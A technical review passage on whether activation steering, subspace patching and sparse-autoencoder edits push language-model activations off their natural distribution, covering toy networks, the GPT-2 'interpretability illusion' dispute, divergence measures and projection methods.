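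In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each answer in a task about days of the week, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's probability moved through the days in order, whereas on the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days. They ran the same test with months, letters and ages, and on some straight paths unrelated tokens near the midpoint became more probable than any single answer.

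Steering along the curve may still produce unnatural activations. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and found that the activations form seven clusters with empty arcs between them. They also tested whether time of day might fill the gaps, for instance by moving late Monday closer to Tuesday. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. On this evidence, steering from Monday to Tuesday along the fitted circle passes through states that ordinary text does not produce.

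Gupta and colleagues mostly steered at layer 2, while Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, close to the output, with prompts that ask for the answer directly. Gupta and colleagues found a smoother response at layer 28, so the gaps may matter less there.

### Repetition across tokens

Researchers usually steer at every token, including those the model generates. Mishra and colleagues write the steered activation at position $i$ as

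$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, \tilde{s}_i) + \lambda v ,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, $\lambda$ is its strength, $\tilde{s}_i$ is the current token, $\tilde{r}_{<i}$ stands for the earlier steered activations, and $F$ is the model's ordinary computation.

Earlier edits influence a new position through attention and through the text, because the steered model may have chosen the token $\tilde{s}_i$, which passes through the whole model from the first layer. Suppose a researcher adds 5 units of a bridge feature at every token. After the model has written a few words about bridges, the text alone might activate the feature at a strength of 2, bringing the total to 7. Clamping would hold this feature at 5, but other features related to bridges would still rise.

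In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue that small changes can compound in this way across layers and tokens until they amount to "oversteering". To avoid this, their method edits the model's stored attention data once, before generation begins. They do not measure how the shift grows.

The evidence from generated text is suggestive. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) varied the share of tokens it steered in Llama 3.1 8B and measured perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss and is higher for less predictable text.

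| Share of tokens steered | Perplexity | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 27.2 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 33.5 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 44.1 | 0.11 |
| All | 48.6 | 0.12 |

Perplexity rises roughly in step with the share of steered tokens. More steering therefore damages the text more, but the results do not clearly show that the damage compounds. Perplexity is also measured on the output, so it is only indirect evidence about the activations.

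Long generation causes its own problems. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) had a model write long narratives with its own output repeatedly fed back as input. The narratives drifted under every method tried, and incoherent language increased most under static steering. Experimenters who see a steered model drift off topic therefore need to compare it with an unsteered run of the same length.

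### Measuring the divergence

The simplest measure is the distance between the edited activation and the original, but for an additive edit this is just the length of the added vector, which the researcher already knows. Measuring the distance to the nearest natural activation instead can give nearly the same result. Mishra and colleagues compared steered activations in three small models with the activations that every token in the vocabulary would produce at the same position. None matched, and the closest usually came from the token already there. Raw distance also ignores how much natural activations vary in each direction. A shift of 5 units is trivial along a direction where they vary by hundreds of units, but large along one where they vary by a tenth of a unit.

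The earth mover's distance (EMD) compares whole samples. For $N$ natural activations $h_i$ and $N$ edited ones $\hat{h}_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|h_i - \hat{h}_{\pi(i)}\big\| ,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the two samples. Two finite samples of natural activations differ as well, so the number means little without a natural–natural baseline. Because the EMD is an average, it can also hide rare failures. If 99 edited activations in 100 coincide with natural ones and the last is 50 units away from its partner, the EMD is only 0.5. It also misses natural activations that end up on the wrong prompts.

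Grant and colleagues supplement the EMD with measures based on nearby natural activations. One measures the distance from the edited activation to a flat surface fitted to its neighbours. Another measures how well a weighted sum of the neighbours, with weights that add up to 1, can rebuild the edited activation. Both can fail to detect gaps between natural activations. For example, the midpoint between a Monday activation and a Tuesday activation is half of one plus half of the other, so the rebuilding error is zero even if no text produces that midpoint. Estimating the density of natural activations would reveal the gap in principle, but such estimates are unreliable in spaces with thousands of dimensions unless the sample is huge.

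With an SAE, a researcher can also *re-encode* the edited activation, which means running the encoder on it and comparing the resulting feature strengths with the intended ones. This detects the unwanted activity of feature 1 in the overlap example, but not negative strengths, because the encoder replaces them with zero. If a researcher subtracts $2d_2$ on a token where feature 2 was inactive, the encoder can output a strength of zero for feature 2, just as it would after a correct ablation. The encoder was also trained only on natural activations, so its outputs are least reliable on the unnatural ones that the check is meant to detect.

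Gupta and colleagues took a different approach and measured how strongly a later layer responds to a small change in the activation, because earlier work had found weaker responses around natural activations. The response was weakest at the seven weekdays and stronger between them, which agrees with the clusters in web text. However, the measure relies on a link between natural activations and weaker responses, so it can't be independent evidence for that link.

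Grant and colleagues applied the EMD to three common methods:

| Method | What the researchers compared with natural activations | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Activations after adding the average difference between two conditions | 100 contexts, four token positions, every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Sparse autoencoder | Reconstructions $\hat{x}$, without any feature edit | 2,000 vectors, layer 25 of the same model |
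| Boundless distributed alignment search | Activations after swapping a learned subspace between two prompts | 1,000 vectors |

The EMD exceeded the natural–natural baseline for all three. This is good evidence that divergence is common, even among methods that change behaviour as intended with high accuracy. The paper stresses that this does not make the methods invalid, since whether divergence does harm is a separate question. It also notes that the EMD did not always match how divergent the activations looked in two-dimensional plots.

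The SAE result shows that reconstructions differ as a group from natural activations, as expected from the reconstruction error. This difference matters when the reconstruction fully replaces the original activation, but not when an edit preserves the reconstruction error. The comparison also does not measure how far a feature edit moves an activation, which depends on the feature and the strength the researcher chooses.

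### Steering vectors as inputs to an autoencoder

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, when researchers run a working steering vector through an SAE to find out what it consists of. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that the resulting list of features can be badly misleading, because steering vectors are unlike the inputs the SAE was trained on.

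Their main example is a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They computed it from 340 pairs of prompts by subtracting the activations on one answer from those on the other and averaging the differences. The vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the first term in the encoder's formula, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + a_i)$, is small and the constant $a_i$ largely determines the output.

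Mayne and colleagues ran the encoder on a vector of zeros, which contains no information. Four of the five strongest features were the same as for the corrigibility steering vector. The strongest, feature 4888, had a strength of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros.

Ordinary activations contain a component that is present regardless of the text. For feature 4888, this component makes $w_i \cdot x$ strongly negative, and the SAE has learned a constant of 86.20 to offset it, so the feature is usually close to zero. A steering vector made by subtracting one activation from another lacks this component, and scaling the vector up to a normal length does not restore it, so the constant has nothing to offset. Edited activations mostly avoid this particular problem because they still contain the original activation.

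The SAE also makes errors on differences between activations because its encoder cannot output the negative strengths needed to represent features that decreased. Mayne and colleagues subtracted the activations on one set of prompts from those on another, and 51.2% of the features active on either set were stronger on the subtracted set. The SAE can also report a decrease in one feature as activity in another. Features 14004 and 3517 have decoder directions with a cosine of −0.82, so subtracting 10 units of the first raises the reading along the second by 8.2. Feature 14004 had decreased in the corrigibility vector, but the SAE gave it a strength of zero and reported activity in feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts.

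Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the feature strengths. Every input to the SAE is then a natural activation, and the differences can be negative. But each comparison now involves two reconstructions, each with its own error. They left testing for later work, so it is not yet clear from their paper whether a vector built this way steers as well as the original.

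## What does a model do with an activation outside its usual distribution?

Many off-distribution activations do no harm. The layers after an edit are insensitive to many differences between activations, so an activation that no text produces can still lead to the usual output. An edit is worrying when it opens a hidden pathway. Researchers have fully worked out such cases in tiny networks with hand-chosen weights. The evidence from language models is less direct, and researchers disagree about the best-known example.

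### Divergence that does no harm

The simplest harmless case involves a single weight matrix $W$. Its null space is the set of vectors $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Adding such a vector to an activation $h$ leaves the matrix's output unchanged, because $W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any function $\psi$, such as all the layers that follow an edit. For a set $X$ of activations, they define the *behavioural null-space* as

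$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X \,\}.$$

If an edited activation differs from a natural one in $X$ only by a vector in this set, $\psi$ gives the same output for both, however unusual the edited activation is.

The steps inside $\psi$ may still differ. Suppose a unit adds two numbers and the activation is $(1, 1)$. Adding $(5, -5)$ changes the activation to $(6, -4)$, but the sum is still 2. This edit invalidates a claim about how much each number contributes to the sum, but not a claim about the sum itself. In a deeper network, an edit can also change several intermediate layers in ways that cancel before the output. Whether a divergence is harmless therefore depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Grant and colleagues conclude that a complete list of harmless divergences is impossible because the list depends on the claim.

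Their main example is a variable that affects later layers only through its sign. Suppose it is always 2 when a second variable is low and 5 when the second variable is high. Patching 2 into an activation where the second variable is high creates a combination that no input produces. The output stays the same because 2 and 5 are both positive, and the experimenter can still correctly identify the direction that carries the variable. Researchers sometimes even want to edit the null-space, because changing a direction is the only way to test whether it has no effect.

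The definition requires the output to stay the same for every activation in $X$, but an experimenter observes this only on the prompts tested, which is much weaker evidence.

### A pathway that opens only under the edit

Grant and colleagues also constructed a network in which a hidden pathway produces the expected answer. It takes four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, passes them to three units and adds up the results:

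$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)\\
s &= u_1 + u_2 + u_3 .
\end{aligned}$$

A positive score $s$ means class A. The network has only four natural activations, two for each class, labelled A1, A2, B1 and B2 in the table below. The experimenter tries to turn class B into class A by adding the average difference between the classes:

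$$(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) - (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5).$$

| Activation | Values | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

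The patch makes the network classify both class-B activations as class A, with the same scores, 0.5 and 0.25, that natural class-A activations receive. But B1's score comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural activations. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the patch's success that the network normally recognises class A this way.

Unlike B1, B2 gets its score from the first unit, which A1 also uses. After the patch, B2 is also at a point that no input produces, so an off-distribution activation can take an ordinary route through the network. Grant and colleagues write that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating an off-distribution circuit, but this is true only of B1.

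As a further check, they move each patched activation to the nearest weighted average of the natural class-A activations. The positive score disappears, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. The check is unconvincing in this network. Both patched activations move to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the midpoint between A1 and A2, where all three units are silent. Every other point on the line between A1 and A2 has a positive score. The check therefore rejects B2 as well, even though its effect came from an ordinary unit.

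### Effects that appear only in some contexts

A hidden pathway can also have consequences that the original experiment misses. Grant and colleagues call these *dormant behavioural changes*, which are effects that are absent in one set of contexts and present in another. They extend the same network with a number $c$ that represents the context, and with three possible classes:

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1 .$$

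The network predicts the class with the largest value and breaks ties in alphabetical order. For B1 after the patch, $u_3 = 0.5$ and the other units are zero, so $y_A = y_B = 0.25$ and $y_C = c - 0.5$. The network therefore predicts A if $c$ is at most 0.75 and C if it is larger.

Without the patch, the third unit is always zero and $y_C = c - 1$. The network predicts C when this exceeds the larger of $y_A$ and $y_B$, which happens above $c = 1.25$ for A1, B1 and B2, and above $c = 1.5$ for A2. Grant and colleagues say only that values of $c$ below 1 would not naturally lead to class C, which is true but understates the gap. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the patch makes B1 predict C, which no natural activation does in that range. B2 does not have this problem because its threshold is still 1.25 after the patch.

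An experimenter who tests only contexts with $c$ near zero would see the patch turn B into A every time, no matter how many prompts they tried. They would need contexts with a higher $c$ to see any other result, and in a language model nobody knows in advance which property of the context plays the role of $c$.

These examples prove that a model can behave correctly after an edit and still have a hidden pathway. They cannot show how often training produces such a pathway, because the researchers chose the weights to create it.

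### The subspace-patching illusion

The best-known example from a trained language model involves patching along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe what they call an interpretability illusion. To patch a direction, given by a unit vector $v$, an experimenter gives the activation $x$ the same reading along $v$ as an activation $x'$ from another prompt:

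$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + \big((x' - x)\cdot v\big)\, v .$$

The patch adds a multiple of $v$, and the difference between the two prompts determines the multiple. To change the output, $v$ needs two properties. The activations on the two prompts must differ along it, and movement along it must affect later layers. A direction that the model really uses to distinguish the prompts has both. The illusion arises because an experimenter can also obtain them from two unrelated directions:

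$$v_{\text{illusory}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\big).$$

Activations vary along the disconnected direction with no effect on later layers, and they hardly vary along the dormant direction, which later layers do depend on.

A patch can produce the expected output through a unit that is normally dormant, as a network with three hidden units shows. The network turns a number $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and then computes $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, so its output equals its input. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the input to the output. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to $(1, 0, 1)$, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. An experimenter would expect this output from copying the input, but the third unit still has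 the value 1, and the increase comes entirely from the second.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". According to earlier circuit work by Wang and colleagues, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and heads in later layers use it to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8, which processes each token position separately, sits between these heads but contributes little to the task.

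This feed-forward layer computes 3,072 hidden numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are therefore disconnected, meaning that they have no effect on anything later.

The researchers searched for a direction with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names, and measured the percentage by which this reduced the difference in log probability between the correct name and the wrong one. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the wrong name is more likely.

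| What the patch changes | Hidden activation of feed-forward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The three results are similar in the residual stream, but in the feed-forward layer the learned direction has a sizeable effect that mostly disappears when the disconnected part is removed. Patching the whole layer even makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The comparison is inexact because no direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so the researchers instead removed the part that does not affect three of the name-copying heads.

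They also found that what the feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, measured along the direction those heads use, barely distinguished the two name orders in ordinary runs but distinguished them strongly after the patch. When they replaced the layer's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This suggests that the effect depends more on where the layer sits in the model than on what it learned.

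The example uses no SAE features, but it is also relevant to steering with them. In a patch, a dormant direction needs a disconnected partner to determine how much of it is added. When steering, the experimenter chooses that amount, so no partner is needed. Adding 2 to the second unit of the small network gives $(1, 2, 1)$ and the same output of 5. SAEs learn to reconstruct variation in activations, so they are unlikely to learn an entirely dormant direction. A decoder direction could still have a dormant component that affects the output only at high steering strength.

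### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, rejected this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such directions exist but think they reflect how networks distribute information. Their main objection is that the test for the illusion also flags a direction that both sides consider correct.

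In the three-unit network, the correct direction is the third unit, $(0, 0, 1)$. It overlaps with $(0, 1, -2)$, a direction along which the output does not change. Removing the overlap leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When Wu and colleagues patch from 5 into 1 with this vector, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, only a fifth of the intended change. The correct direction therefore counts as an illusion under the test.

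This result depends on the vector's length. The remaining vector has a length of about 0.45, but a patch along a direction should use a unit vector. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the patched activation $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of $2 \cdot 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector and claim that rescaling strengthens their objection, but in this example it removes the effect they describe.

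In this network, though, the test fails to single out the illusory direction with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the illusory direction becomes the same unit vector once its disconnected part is removed, so it passes too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct direction. This is a fair criticism of the toy example, but it applies less to GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one and the test gave very different results in the two locations.

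Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that natural activations vary in many directions that the next matrix ignores, and that there is no reason to expect a faithful direction to avoid them all. A large disconnected part is therefore weak evidence of an illusion by itself. The other evidence from GPT-2 is harder to dismiss, especially the change in the feed-forward layer's output.

Wu and colleagues also dispute whether the patch worked at all. It made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their replication, a direction in the residual stream succeeded in about 70% of cases. They add that a percentage reduction in preference can be misleading, because lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing anything important.

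The actual experiment is far from that example. GPT-2 starts with an average log-probability difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Reducing that difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components contribute to this signal, and that three with an effect this large would reliably change the answer. So the patch has a real effect, but in most cases it isn't enough to change the model's answer on its own.

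The reply is more persuasive on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts that GPT2-XL recalls, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can make the model return one known answer without showing how the model stores facts. This objection does not apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect is strongest when the method overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-authored both that version and the reply.

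The correct description of the feed-forward layer is still in dispute. The layer might contain two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel, in which case the patch only separates them. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is possible, and show that rotating the three-unit network turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. They still find cancellation unlikely, because their argument would then imply matching pairs of signals in almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating components, including layers with random weights. Their case is fairly strong as a claim about how GPT-2 normally completes these sentences, because the layer's net contribution in ordinary runs is small under either description.

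### When part of an activation has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask how patching one direction can change the output more than patching the entire activation. They prove that the effects of separately patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

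In the GPT-2 example, the learned direction had an effect of 46.7% and the whole layer had an effect of −8%. If the linear approximation holds, the rest of the layer contributes about −55%. The three-unit network shows how this can happen if we treat its first two units as the feed-forward layer and the third as a path around it. Copying both units from input 5 changes $(1, 0)$ to $(5, 0)$ and leaves the output unchanged. The illusory direction contributes $(2, 2)$ to this change, which raises the output by 4, and the rest contributes $(2, -2)$, which lowers it by 4. This arithmetic is compatible with either side of the dispute because it doesn't establish whether the cancelling parts are meaningful.

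The theorem helps explain why learned directions have such large effects. The usual training objective for DAS rewards the direction for making the desired answer more probable, with no upper limit on the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this just before the model's output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. On a task about film reviews, the learned directions had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect in six small models. Changing only the objective, so that it aimed for the effect of changing the input, removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

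Earlier in the network, the usual objective also produced directions that had larger effects than patching the whole activation at most of the places tested, including some where the whole-activation patch had no significant effect. Most of this came from changes in attention: the learned direction could make later tokens attend to a place when the ordinary patch did not. This is evidence from trained language models that an edit can work through a route that the natural difference between two prompts does not use.

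Training an SAE only to reconstruct activations does not create this incentive, because the objective ignores the effect of an intervention. Researchers could reintroduce some of the problem by trying thousands of features and keeping those with the largest effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested directions from DAS, so their experiments do not show how large this selection effect would be.

### How models respond to growing perturbations

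One can also change an activation gradually and record how the output responds. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt towards its value on another. They found regions in which small changes barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes sharply. Dissimilar prompts fell into different regions. Randomly initialised models had no such regions. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models, including OLMo-7B, an open model they examined at several stages of training.

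A plausible explanation is that models learn to suppress the slight interference between overlapping features. They would then suppress an edit that stays within a stable region in much the same way.

The same experiment complicates the search for hidden pathways. A path between two prompts usually crosses only one boundary, but hundreds or thousands of units switch on or off along the way. In the hand-built network, one newly active unit was enough to identify the hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units switch on as a safeguard, but in a language model this check would flag many changes that have little to do with the output.

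In 2026, Gupta and colleagues found weaker responses around the seven weekdays, which provides some more recent support for stable regions. However, the results cover only one concept, and they designed the experiment to study that concept's geometry.

### Activations built from features

If models respond differently to natural activations than to others, one can test whether they respond to activations built from SAE features as they do to natural ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of a ten-token prompt, and moved it towards a target in 100 steps of 0.5 units each (a typical activation has a length of about 56). At each step, they measured how far the final layer's activation had moved from its original value,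 and they then recorded where this distance changed most steeply.

They compared several kinds of target:

- a real activation from another prompt
- a random vector from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations
- features chosen at random, with the strengths of the features active in the starting activation
- features that are active about as often as the original ones, again with the original strengths
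- features that also match the angles between the strongest original feature and the others

The last type is the most structured. In addition, the cosine between its strongest feature and the original strongest feature is about 0.42, roughly the typical cosine between two real activations.

The researchers repeated the experiment with steps that each covered 1% of the distance to the target. The gaps in the table are Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much two distributions differ.

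| Target | Distance to the steepest change | Gap from real | Share of the way to the target | Gap from real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 52% | 0 |
| Random vector | 26.2 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.62 |
| Random features | 25.7 | 0.39 | 55% | 0.19 |
| Features matched for frequency | 24.9 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.27 |
| Features matched for frequency and angles | 21.7 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.22 |

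GPT-2 is more sensitive to movement towards a real activation than towards a random vector. With steps of fixed length, a structured combination of features comes close to a real activation in this respect, while randomly chosen features do not. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations are more than a "bag" of features and that the relations between features matter.

The second pair of columns weakens this conclusion. Structured targets tend to lie closer to the starting point, so the steepest change comes after a shorter distance. When each step covers the same share of the path, all three combinations of features give similar results. The random features match real activations slightly better than the structured ones, although the paper's text ranks them last. The best-supported result is that combinations of features resemble real activations more than random vectors do,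 which suggests that SAE directions capture something about how GPT-2 processes activations.

A second experiment is stronger evidence that combinations of features can be unnatural. The researchers started from each kind of activation, moved towards a random vector, and recorded how far they got before the final layer changed by more than 20 units. Real activations tolerated the largest perturbations. The structured combinations tolerated about as much as random vectors, and the combinations matched only for frequency tolerated less. Activations made entirely from learned features, with strengths taken from a real activation, were therefore less stable than real ones. Reconstruction error explained very little of the difference.

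These experiments replace every active feature at once, so they do not measure what happens when a researcher edits one feature and preserves the rest of the activation. They also cover only one layer of one small model. A sharp rise in KL divergence may also come partly from the measure itself. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the KL divergence of the output stays flat and then rises sharply even when they perturb the last layer just before the model computes token probabilities, where no later layer could be suppressing noise. Their preferred measure, distance at the final layer, usually rises slowly in a straight line before the steep part instead of staying completely flat.

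Even so, the curves are a reason not to assume that an edit's effect grows in proportion to its strength. A feature that appears to do nothing at low strength may still have an effect when the edit is large enough, and dividing a large effect at ten times the natural maximum by ten is not a reliable way to estimate the effect at ordinary strength. The effect also depends on the direction of the edit. Giglemiani and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jack Lindsey in which ablating a feature affected performance significantly more than doubling its strength did, although both edits move the activation equally far.

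It would therefore help to know the steering strength at which the output begins to change sharply. If that strength is within the feature's natural range, the model probably changes in a similar way on ordinary text. If it is far above that range, the output may depend on a response that ordinary text never triggers, even when the output is about the right concept.

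## How can an edit be kept close to ordinary activations?

The easiest precaution is to set a feature to a strength it already reaches on ordinary text. A researcher can run the SAE over a large sample of text, record how strongly the feature activates, and set it to, for example, the 90th percentile of those values instead of ten times their maximum.

An edit that keeps a feature within its observed range often has too little effect to study. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside that range to get interesting results. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. Values as extreme as 100 times the maximum made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect they needed large values because they changed one feature at a time, whereas real text would activate several related features together. If they are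 right, a more natural edit would raise all of those features by the amounts that real text produces.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes an edit that stays closer to the natural range by clamping hazard-associated features to one or two times their average strength on true-positive cases. According to the paper's title, mechanistic methods could not correct the model's errors. Natural strengths may therefore be too weak here as well, although the failure could have other causes.

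A range limit can also work as a floor or a ceiling that leaves most tokens alone. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) does this with a direction $v$ that separates a chatbot's usual persona from other characters. Its *activation capping* replaces the activation $h$ by

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the reading along $v$ and $\tau$ is the lowest reading allowed. If $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 2 and the reading is 1, the edit adds exactly one unit of $v$. If the reading is already 2.5, nothing changes. The researchers set $\tau$ to the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 sampled responses. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a similar rule. It edits only tokens on the wrong side of a learned boundary, and moves their reading to a target computed from the average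 and spread of readings on good examples.

Both methods avoid pushing an activation further when it is already where the experimenter wants it. But each controls only one reading, and even a normal value of that reading can conflict with the rest of the activation.

### Borrowing values from real prompts

Removing a component requires putting something in its place. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. The objection is weaker for SAE features than for attention heads, because most features are already zero on most tokens. But it does apply to features that jointly rebuild a dominant direction and cancel each other in other directions. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature's contribution outside the dominant direction. This caused 88–100% of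 the damage of removing the whole feature.

The main alternatives are *mean ablation*, which replaces the component's value with its average over a set of prompts, and *resample ablation*, which replaces it with the value from another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that both keep the model closer to its usual activations and remove only information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt is an English sentence, for example, neither method removes the information that the text is English. An average can still be unnatural. If the seven weekdays lie on a circle, their average is the centre, where there is no weekday. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) therefore considers resampling probably the most principled choice, though it takes more compute because the experimenter has to run many replacements and average their effects.

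Even a replacement value taken from real text can harm the model's performance by inserting false information, as well as by removing information the model needed. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect *spoofing* and the second *deletion*. A spoofed value may make the model treat one prompt like another, or it may conflict with the components that the experimenter left unchanged and produce a state that never arose in training.

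To separate the effect of spoofing from that of deleting information, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2 small, with sentences about Mary and John like those in the work on subspace patching. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 33% of the damage of mean ablation and 18% of the damage of resampling. Any excess over the best constant must come from spoofing, because all four methods delete all the component's information about the prompt. By this measure, resampling usually did worse than mean ablation, even though it inserts only natural values. The best constant may not be natural itself, however, because the search only minimizes damage and can settle on a value that no text produces.

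Values from a closely matched prompt, with the same wording but different names, worked much better, and the best constant caused 89% as much damage. Such pairs are hard to write for many behaviours, because the tokens have to line up and the prompts should differ in only one respect.

Matched prompts are no guarantee either, as an example by Grant and colleagues shows. A layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4,$$

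and on every real input $h_1 = h_2$, so the first two numbers cancel. One input gives $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $y = 1$, and another gives $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ and $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the second input into the first produces $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and $y = -1$. The output now matches the second input exactly, although $h_2$ never influences the decision on real inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

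### Projecting the edited activation

Another approach is to make the edit first and then move the result to the nearest point in a region fitted to natural activations. One such region is the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the natural activations of some class. Another is a flat surface fitted to nearby activations. If $\mu$ is the average of the neighbours and the columns of $Q$ are the main directions in which they vary, the projection is

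$$\Pi(x) = \mu + QQ^{\top}(x - \mu).$$

Both methods need a large sample of natural activations of the right class, and both assume that points between those samples also belong to that class. This assumption fails in the hand-built ReLU network described earlier. The network assigns class A only to activations with a positive score, but the midpoint between the two natural class-A activations scores 0. The convex hull of class A therefore contains a point that the network does not classify as A. Projection onto the line through the two natural activations leads to the same midpoint.

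A more flexible method learns the shape of the natural region from data. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on one billion activations from Llama models. To correct a steered activation $a$, they rescale it, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$z = (1-t)\,a + t\,\epsilon ,$$

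with $t = 0.5$, and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should be an activation of the kind the model has learned to expect, with the steered concept still present. A larger $t$ allows more correction but preserves less of the edit.

Unlike most work on projection, this study tested SAE features. The researchers steered Llama 8B with 500 randomly chosen features and had another language model grade the output for fluency and for the presence of the concept. At a given level of fluency, the concept was more present in the output when the correction was used. This suggests that SAE steering sometimes fails because the activations are unnatural, and not only because features are mislabeled.

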